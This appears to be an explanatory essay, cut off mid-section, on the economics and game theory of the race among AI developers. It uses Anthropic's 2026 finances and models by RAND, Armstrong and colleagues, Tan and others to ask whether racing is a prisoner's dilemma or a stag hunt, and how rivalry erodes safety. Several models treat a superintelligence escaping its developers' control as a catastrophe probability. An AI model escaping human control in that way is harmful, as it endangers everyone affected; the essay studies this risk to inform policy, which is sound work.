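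Headlines about the filing often reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of that is an accounting charge on money Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders can convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it had not paid that money to anyone. The operating loss is a much better measure of what the race costs.

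Revenue growth of this size is the best evidence against the simplest version of the waste argument, in which the companies compete for a fixed prize. OpenAI's revenue also grew several-fold in 2025 and 2026, so Anthropic's new revenue cannot all have come from taking OpenAI's existing business. The number of customers that brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Many were presumably spending heavily on AI for the first time.

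The same figures cast doubt on the idea that nobody pulls ahead. Unless the whole market also grew 14-fold in a year, Anthropic's share of it rose. Yet Anthropic did not lead Epoch's index of overall capability at any time between September 2024 and June 2026. Strength in programming is a plausible reason for its growth, since coding is among the main things its customers use its models for. Evidently, one developer can gain market share while its rivals remain close to it on a capability index.

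Anthropic's extra spending may have paid for itself. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $15.1 billion higher than a year earlier, and its operating costs were $13.7 billion higher, or $1.11 of new revenue for each new dollar of cost. Whether the industry as a whole came out ahead depends on how much of that revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals. Suppose that the extra costs produced all the extra revenue, and that rivals saved nothing when they lost a customer. If more than about a tenth of the new revenue would otherwise have gone to those rivals, the industry gained less than Anthropic spent. The test is crude because rivals do save the cost of serving the customers they lose, and research done in 2026 may bring in money for years.

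OpenAI's losses deepened in the quarter when Anthropic made its small profit, according to Mint, so the two together were probably still losing money. A joint loss is worse than the result in the simplest contest model, where equal rivals keep half the prize, unless the companies are paying now for profits they expect later. By the time of the filing, technology shares had fallen worldwide over fears that spending on data centres and chips would not pay off quickly enough, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Even so, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had made a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

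Most of the spending is still to come. In June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. But Parekh attributes $895 billion of computing commitments to it, about 27 times its annual revenue at the rate of early 2026. The commitments may prove sensible if revenue keeps multiplying, but if it levels off while payments are still due, Anthropic could suffer the kind of loss that the contest model predicts. Its customers pay mainly according to use, and five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue, so its revenue could fall faster than its obligations.

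The data support some of the waste argument's predictions better than others. The leading models are close and spending has risen steeply, but the ranking has been less stable than the argument suggests, and the prize has grown enormously. Whether the developers would have earned more by all holding back remains unknown. A company that slowed down alone would learn only how many customers it loses when its rivals keep going, which is the sucker's payoff. The reward for joint restraint would show up only if all the main developers slowed down together for long enough to affect their sales. Until then, the companies' accounts fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would have made more money at a slower pace. They fit deadlock about equally well, since racing may have contributed to the market's rapid growth.

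## When is the race a prisoner's dilemma, and when is it another game?

Theorists can't tell from sales figures which game AI developers are playing, so they assume what each side stands to gain or lose and work out which game follows. In 2025 and 2026 they used this method to argue for several different games. They disagree mostly about how much danger haste adds and whether one side can reduce that danger by holding back alone.

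The simplest model comes from Abraham and colleagues, who built it for RAND. The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and acceleration by either lowers both payoffs by c. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The table uses A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

| What a country does | Its expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
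|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
| Holds, as does its rival (R) | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates, as does its rival (P) | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 40 |
| Holds alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so those 20 percentage points are worth 16. In symbols, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The country also loses c by accelerating. If c is 10, it ends up 6 better off than under joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, it ends up 4 worse off, so it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

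Raising c from 10 to 20 lowers the payoff of every outcome by 10 except joint restraint, which moves from second place to first. A country whose rival accelerates still gains 16 by accelerating too (50 instead of 34 when c is 10, or 40 instead of 24 when c is 20), because the rival has already imposed c on both. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Greater danger makes it possible for both countries to hold back, but they may still race.

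The threshold of 16 depends on the gap in value between first and second place and on how much acceleration improves a country's odds, not on how much good AGI does in total. If second place were worth 80, perhaps because the loser could soon use the winner's technology, the threshold would fall to 4. It would also fall to 4 if a country that accelerated alone improved its odds only from 50–50 to 55–45.

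Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger, which could change the game again. Suppose that one accelerating country reduces each side's payoff by 10, but two reduce it by 30. Accelerating alone still yields 66 and holding alone 34, while a joint race yields only 30 each. A country that expects its rival to race then does better by holding, which makes the game chicken.

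### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The post responds to people who treat the race as inescapable. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued on social media that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas people who fear AI believe that building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that held back would also have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that fear of catastrophe could restrain the two sides only if the probability of catastrophe were well above 50%.

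In the post's model, winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth −W, since the winner takes from the loser. With probability p the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides get −D. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone is sure to win, and if both build, each has an even chance. The payoffs are therefore:

- T (build alone) = (1 − p)W − pD
- R (neither builds) = 0
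- P (both build) = −pD, because the even chances of W and −W cancel out
- S (hold alone) = −(1 − p)W − pD

If the rival builds, building always beats holding, by (1 − p)W. Building alone beats joint restraint when (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or p < W/(W + D). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold and a stag hunt when p is above it. With W = 10 and D = 90, the threshold is 10%.

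| Probability of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the line falls to 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if D equals W, meaning that losing control of a superintelligence is no worse than losing the race. The post's author thinks losing control could be far worse, since it might mean human extinction, and adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer a joint halt to building alone.

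The derivation is correct, but we can't tell which game an executive is playing from their estimate of the danger alone. The post compares building a superintelligence with never building one, while developers who talk about slowing down usually mean building the same thing later and more carefully. In that case, the relevant danger is the additional danger from hurrying.

An example that combines the two models shows how much this matters. As before, W = 10 and D = 90, and a side that rushes alone wins 70% of the time, as in the RAND model. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if anyone rushes. If it would still be 9% at a careful pace, rushing alone yields −5.4 and joint care yields −8.1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a careful pace would cut it to 5%, joint care yields −4.5 and the game is a stag hunt. Two executives could therefore both tell an interviewer that the risk is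 10% and be in different games, because one of them thinks slowing down would barely reduce it.

The post also assumes that the two sides are equally likely to win. The dividing line doesn't depend on this, as the author points out, but a strong favourite may have no interest in a halt. Take the case in which the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning when both build. That side expects 1.2 from a joint race and 0 from a joint halt, so for the favourite the game is deadlock. The underdog expects −10.2 from the race and would much prefer a joint halt.

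The other major assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, because the first superintelligence prevents any other. If the loser also finishes its AI, and that AI has the same independent chance p of escaping control, a second builder adds to the danger. Matching a rival is then the better choice only when p is below W/D. With D nine times W, this limit is about 11%, so the game is a stag hunt only when p is between 10% and 11%. Above that, each side does best by holding back even if its rival builds, which makes the game harmony. If the loser's AI is half as likely as the winner's to cause a catastrophe, the game is a stag hunt from 10% to 22%. In a reply under the post, the author agrees that the game could be harmony at higher probabilities.

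Another commenter questioned the values of W and D. An early superintelligence might let a leader live far longer instead of dying of old age, so winning could be worth a great deal to that person. If the leader considered winning twice as good as a catastrophe would be bad, the dividing line would rise to 67%. The formula uses the values of whoever makes the decision, and the public might rank the same outcomes differently.

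### When the rival is already racing

In both of these models, a side whose rival races should race too, however terrible the possible catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) centres on this point. In Tan's model, each rival decides whether to deploy AGI or wait. A catastrophe would ruin both rivals whichever of them caused it, so the same loss appears in the payoffs from deploying and from waiting, and it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rivals deploy AGI even though each expects to be worse off for it.

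The same effect appears in the RAND numbers. If c is 100, each country gets −40 when both race and −56 if it alone holds back. Both therefore race, although joint restraint would give each of them 60. Tan finds that a more serious catastrophe widens the suicide region, because deployment becomes a loss in more cases but nobody stops. He also doubts that smaller AI disasters would serve as a warning, since the prize for coming first would remain.

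Tan presents this as a correction to Abraham and colleagues. He says they model countries that haven't started racing, whereas the rivals in his model already have. However, mutual racing is also an equilibrium in their stag hunt, so the two models are compatible. Tan starts his players in that bad equilibrium and gives whoever arrives second a payoff of about zero. The remaining dispute is whether AI developers, or the United States and China, are already stuck in mutual racing.

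The cancellation also depends on the assumption that holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a country that pauses and wins has none. Pausing here means working as safely as possible, so a country that pauses may still win. If the leading country pauses, it lowers the danger for everyone, because it is still likely to win.

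The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the size of the lead and the harm from a catastrophe. The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas and assume that the winner takes everything and the better-placed country usually wins. A country prefers to pause when the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win, is above its threshold.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
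|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | At any cost | Above 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | Above 3.7 | Above 16.8 |

Two equal countries race if the cost is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one country is ahead and the cost is 3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it still wins about two times in three even if the laggard races. The laggard races, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The researchers call this Subversion.

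Above a cost of 3.7, the laggard also prefers to pause if the leader does, and it can count on the leader to pause. Both then pause without needing to trust each other, whereas two evenly matched developers would still need trust at that cost. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium more stable, though it also creates the cases in which the laggard exploits the leader's caution.

The result assumes that a pause removes all risk, which is optimistic. The 15% figure comes from the authors' reading of expert surveys and could easily be wrong. The paper is also a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. The authors nevertheless concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

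Fudenberg and Koh find a broadly similar pattern for two companies that can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. When the danger is intermediate, the companies may settle into either. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The danger in their model depends on the most advanced AI, so the leading company can limit it by stopping until its rival catches up. If they are right about this, a severe danger can restrain the leader, contrary to Tan's conclusion.

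### Is winning worth the risk?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the value of winning as well as the danger. They first reconstruct the case for racing made by writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast has reportedly influenced American policymakers. On this view, AGI would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else. A country's payoff is then 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

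They then lower two of these numbers. The number for a joint race falls from 2 to 1 because haste leaves less time to deal with several dangers. Even if engineers could make an AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted, the owner might misuse it, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop its completion. The number for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a narrow lead may not bring domination. Rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and turning better AI into military strength might take years of making weapons.

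Racing alone now gives a country the same payoff as joint restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a country that races does just as well if its rival holds back (3 either way) and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case would be stronger if they also counted the danger from a single racer, as Abraham and colleagues do. Taking another 1 from both countries when only one races would leave the racer with 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, and the game would be a stag hunt.

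They also argue that racing may convince a rival that it has to race as well. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between governments, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, so a country that started one might create the opponent it feared. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. The argument works well if the rival is in a stag hunt and only needs reassurance. But if the rival is in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it gains by racing when the other side holds back.

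Some people think a joint race would be better than joint restraint, which would make the game a deadlock. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with this view but set out the reasons for it. AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and restraint would delay those benefits. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study, in which case slowing AI down would slow their work too and improve safety less than it seems to.

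The RAND model gives joint racing the highest total payoff only if c is negative, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible. That is reasonable if c covers only the danger, but their one-shot model leaves out the value of getting AGI sooner. Suppose that racing brings AGI two years earlier and that benefits lose 5% of their value for each year of delay. Each country's expected payoff would then rise from 60 to about 66 before subtracting the danger. If c is 4, a joint race yields 62 and the game is deadlock. If c is 10, it yields 56 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. People who agree about almost everything except the size of c could therefore disagree about whether racing leaves both countries worse off.

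The danger may also build up over time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round on its own is a deadlock, but accumulating risk can make the whole game a prisoner's dilemma.

### Sabotage as well as speed

Countries can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a model in which the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. The RAND model shifts in the same direction when a large enough c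 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt.

A treaty that covered only the speed of development would not solve Root's problem. Each country could keep to the agreed pace and still damage the other's data centres. If both expected this, joint restraint would be worth less to them than it is in the models of speed.

Other strategists propose that countries keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects if either tries to pull ahead. This would reduce the temptation payoff, since a country that raced alone could no longer expect to benefit from its lead. In the RAND example with c = 10, an expected loss of more than 6 from sabotage would make racing alone unattractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but worry that it could lead to war, especially if projects became so secure that only missiles could stop them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to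 Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Two players in different games

In most of these models, both sides have the same view of the danger. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both leave differing beliefs to future work, but the RAND numbers can illustrate the basic problem. Suppose an optimistic country puts c at 10 and a pessimistic one puts it at 20. The optimist is then in a prisoner's dilemma and the pessimist is in a stag hunt. As in the mixed case above, the optimist's determination to race is enough to make both accelerate.

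By its own estimate, each country does worse by racing than it would have under joint restraint. The optimist gets 50 and the pessimist gets 40, when both could have had 60. An outside observer would see two countries racing equally hard and might conclude that neither took the danger seriously. Convincing evidence about the danger could help where promises couldn't. If it persuaded the optimist to raise its estimate of c from 10 to 20, both countries would be in a stag hunt.

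Even two pessimists may race if each suspects the other of being an optimist. With c = 20, a country that holds back gains 4 if its rival also holds back and loses 16 if its rival accelerates, so it should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. In general, it must be at least 16/c sure. It therefore needs to be almost certain when the danger is only slightly above the threshold, but only 50% sure when c is 32.

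### Enforcement or assurance

The two games need different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 10, each country gains 6 by breaking an agreement even when it is certain the other will keep its word, so trust isn't enough and the agreement needs a penalty. A penalty of more than 6 for accelerating turns the game into a stag hunt, and one of more than 16 makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. The penalty must fall only on the country that accelerates. As Tan shows, a shared loss of any size won't deter a country whose rival is already racing, but a private loss of 17 would. He therefore recommends making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

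In the stag hunt with c = 20, neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that such a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part would be verifying that both sides comply. As Ash's point about secrecy suggests, a country would struggle to become 80% sure that its rival was holding back if the rival could finish a superintelligence in a hidden data centre.

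Inspections are useful in either game, because countries in a stag hunt need reassurance and countries in a prisoner's dilemma need to know when to impose the penalty. Penalties also help in a stag hunt, because they reduce the amount of trust required. With a penalty of 12, a country that puts c at 20 needs to be only 20% sure that its rival will cooperate, and one that puts c at 10 needs to be 40% sure. Negotiators who don't know which game they are in could therefore combine inspections with a moderate penalty.

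Sharing the prize would also help. Tan proposes that the winner pay part of its gains to the loser. In the RAND example, a payment of 20 would narrow the gap between first and second place from 80 to 40 and lower the threshold from 16 to 8. A country that puts c at 10 would then be in a stag hunt, though it would still have to be 80% sure that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself.

None of these arrangements would appeal to players in a deadlock. Outsiders who bear some of the danger might still want to slow them down, but they would have to change the players' minds about the risk, pay them to stop or impose a rule on them.

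## Why can more rivals and closer races make developers less careful?

The games so far mostly let a developer either rush or hold back. In practice a developer can choose how careful to be, and its choice may depend on how many rivals it has and how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

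A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI avoids disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The laggard therefore accepts defeat if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as it can while staying in front, so its safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, safety is 0.2 when enmity is 1, which means an 80% chance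 of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both teams start out completely safe. The leader would win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. But the laggard could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. The leader would have to cut its own safety slightly to get back in front, the laggard would cut again, and so on until the leader's safety was down to 0.4. To win, the laggard would then have to cut its safety to 0.2, and a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's. The leader still wins, as it would have at the start, but its expected payoff is now 0.4 instead of 1, and the laggard's is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

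If the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, µ (mu). Dropping all precautions gains a team 1 unit of speed, so a large µ means skill matters more than taking risks. If µ is 2, enmity is 1, and the teams know one another's capabilities, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. The best team's average lead over the next best is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, and a team with a smaller lead takes less care.

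Extra teams also add to the danger when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins. It expects to win half the time in a race of two but only a fifth of the time in a race of five, so with more rivals it has less to lose by cutting corners.

However, more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and just over 1% for five.

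### Racing towards an outcome that every firm expects to lose from

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. If more firms divide the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

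The economists also find that each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only while the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the work from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had left the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's suicide region rests on the same logic, but in the economists' analysis the number of competitors determines whether firms end up in it.

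More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it. An example with invented numbers follows the same pattern. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. A catastrophe costs every firm 1, and its probability equals the fraction of resources that the winner spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 5% a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI. In the last column, each firm has ten times the resources, which cuts that average to two years.

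| Number of firms | What AGI is worth to each firm on average | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 27% | 28% |

The critical number of firms here is three. With five firms, each has a fifth of a 73% chance of winning a safe AGI, worth about 0.15, and a 27% chance of suffering a catastrophe, so every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But a firm that quit would lose the 0.15 and could still suffer a catastrophe caused by one of the other four.

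In this example, extra speed raises a firm's chance of winning, lowers its rivals' chances, and brings AGI sooner whoever wins. When there are two firms, AGI is good for them on average, so their impatience for it pushes them towards speed. If both are rich, AGI will come soon anyway, so they gain less by hurrying it further and spend a larger fraction on safety. When there are five firms, AGI is bad for them on average, so each holds back a little to postpone it. If all five are rich, AGI will come soon whatever any one of them does. Holding back then delays AGI less, so each firm holds back less.

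A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. Mergers would reduce the number of competitors, but they would also weaken the price competition that has benefited customers. They would not remove the danger either, because a single firm in the example counts only its own loss and still accepts a 22% chance of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

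They also find that a firm can sometimes gain by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too. The gain depends heavily on how much they slow. In the two-firm example, each firm spends 24% of its resources on speed. A firm that commits to 22% comes out very slightly ahead. If it commits to 10%, its rival drops only to 23%, and the committed firm's expected payoff falls by more than half.

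Their last proposal is a public project that puts safety before speed. In the two-firm example, adding a public project that spends 5% of its resources on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 24% to 22%, whereas adding a third ordinary firm would raise it to 25%. The two private firms take no more care than before, though. The risk falls only because the public project might win, and its chance of winning is only about one in ten because it spends so little on speed. According to the Harris School, such a project would also encourage private competitors to be careful. That seems more likely if they expect to share in the benefits of a public AGI, since they would then have less reason to try to beat the project.

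Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about commitments by a single company. He models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule held all three to the speed that is best for them jointly, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. If only one laboratory keeps to that speed, the others slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than it would under the common rule. Gan adds that under some ways of dividing the prize, rivals might not slow down in response at all.

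Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions of the model rather than results. The model separates two reasons for haste. Each laboratory wants to beat the others to the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removing the two reasons, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. So the contest matters most in the scenarios where AI is most dangerous, which is also where a rule on speed would do the most good. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%.

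Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals, but only if the number of laboratories doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own, an extra competitor can make the others slow down. The total danger still rises in the cases he calculates, because something can go wrong at more laboratories.

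### How much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a slightly slower team might still finish first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this luck to the model and replaces the teams with two states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the symbol for enmity. When m is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

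If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level multiplied by enmity. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its technology is now less safe. The two effects balance when safety equals 2/(m × enmity), so each state chooses that level, or 1 if that is smaller. The table shows the result when enmity is 1.

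| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Safety when the states are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 |

A race between evenly matched states is certain to end in disaster only if the smallest lead guarantees victory. If m is 2 or less, evenly matched states take every precaution even if they hate each other, because cutting corners gains them too little.

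Decisiveness can change during a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far extra effort would get them. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. Funding rose steeply, and they went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had raised the fear that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was very unlikely. The history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased both its funding and its tolerance for risk.

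Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser's precautions affect safety as well as the winner's. Each state takes less care than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. The reduction can reach 45% when neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions matter equally.

This appears to contradict the earlier result from the variant of the LessWrong post's model, in which countries were more willing to hold back when the loser's superintelligence could also escape control. The two models combine the danger differently. In the LessWrong variant, a second builder adds a new danger to the first, so a country can remove that danger by not building. Emery-Xu and colleagues average the two states' precautions, so giving the loser's precautions more weight gives the winner's less, and neither state can opt out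 of the race. Their result fits two developers who are both sure to build, while the LessWrong result fits a developer deciding whether to build.

### When the prize is close

Teams may also be less careful when the prize could be won soon. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned the most. Careless teams work v times as fast as careful ones, but have a probability p of losing all their winnings to a disaster.

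If the final prize is near, it outweighs anything the teams earn along the way. Two careful teams split the prize, while two careless teams split it v times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both teams are better off being careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently, if p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

However, careful behaviour can spread only if careful teams earn more than careless ones against a mix of rivals. Suppose half the rivals are careful. A careful team gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, an average of a quarter. If there is no disaster, a careless team gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, an average of three-quarters, and gets it v times sooner. Careful teams therefore earn more only if 1/4 is greater than 3/4 × v(1 − p), which means p must be greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

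If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off being careful once the risk passes 33%, but care spreads only once the risk passes 78%. In a simulation with a risk of 75%, careless teams made up 81% of the population. At a risk of 90%, they disappeared. Han and colleagues also find that carelessness spreads over a wider range of risks when more than two teams race, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which wins the race.

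Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk of disaster is below 33%, enforcing safety would do more harm than good, since the extra speed is worth the risk. But a disaster in their model harms only the careless team. If it also harmed other people, care would become worthwhile at a lower risk, and teams would be too careless over a wider range of risks.

When the prize is very distant, the teams' ordinary earnings matter more than winning it. In that case, at the same risk of 75%, careless teams made up only 13–20% of the population, partly because a team has time to respond to a careless rival. Han and colleagues infer that announcing that AGI is imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions. If they are right, companies that advertise how close they are to AGI make rivals who believe them less careful, even if the claim is false.

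### Is a close race more dangerous than an uneven one?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead always means more safety when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion by letting each state choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until it has learned how to reduce the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A closer race is then more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard deploys the technology while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

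The disagreement comes from whether a gamble can win the race. Without luck, a leader who knows the laggard's capability can always choose a level of safety that keeps it ahead, so the laggard never wins by being reckless. If luck plays a part, a reckless laggard may win, and it has more reason to be reckless than a state that can compete without cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues described a similar pattern, in which the laggard exploits the leader's caution. A large lead is probably safest if it makes the laggard give up, and most dangerous if the laggard thinks one big gamble could still win.

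Stafford and his co-authors also warn that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it. Suppose a weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and two hostile states both consider that too high to use it. If engineers lower the chance to 10%, both states may use it, raising the total chance of disaster from zero to almost 20%. A further improvement to 1% would reduce the total to about 2%. Safety research is most likely to backfire in this way when nobody is yet willing to deploy the riskiest systems.

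In Tan's model, a country gains nothing by waiting to deploy AGI, because waiting doesn't protect it from a catastrophe caused by its rival. This differs from the usual theory of investment, in which a company should delay when the outcome is very uncertain and mistakes are costly, because it may learn something useful. Tan is right if the rival is certain to deploy and coming second is worth about zero. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, losing to a moderately hostile rival is much better than a disaster, and the rival may be waiting too, so each state can gain by delaying.

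### Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

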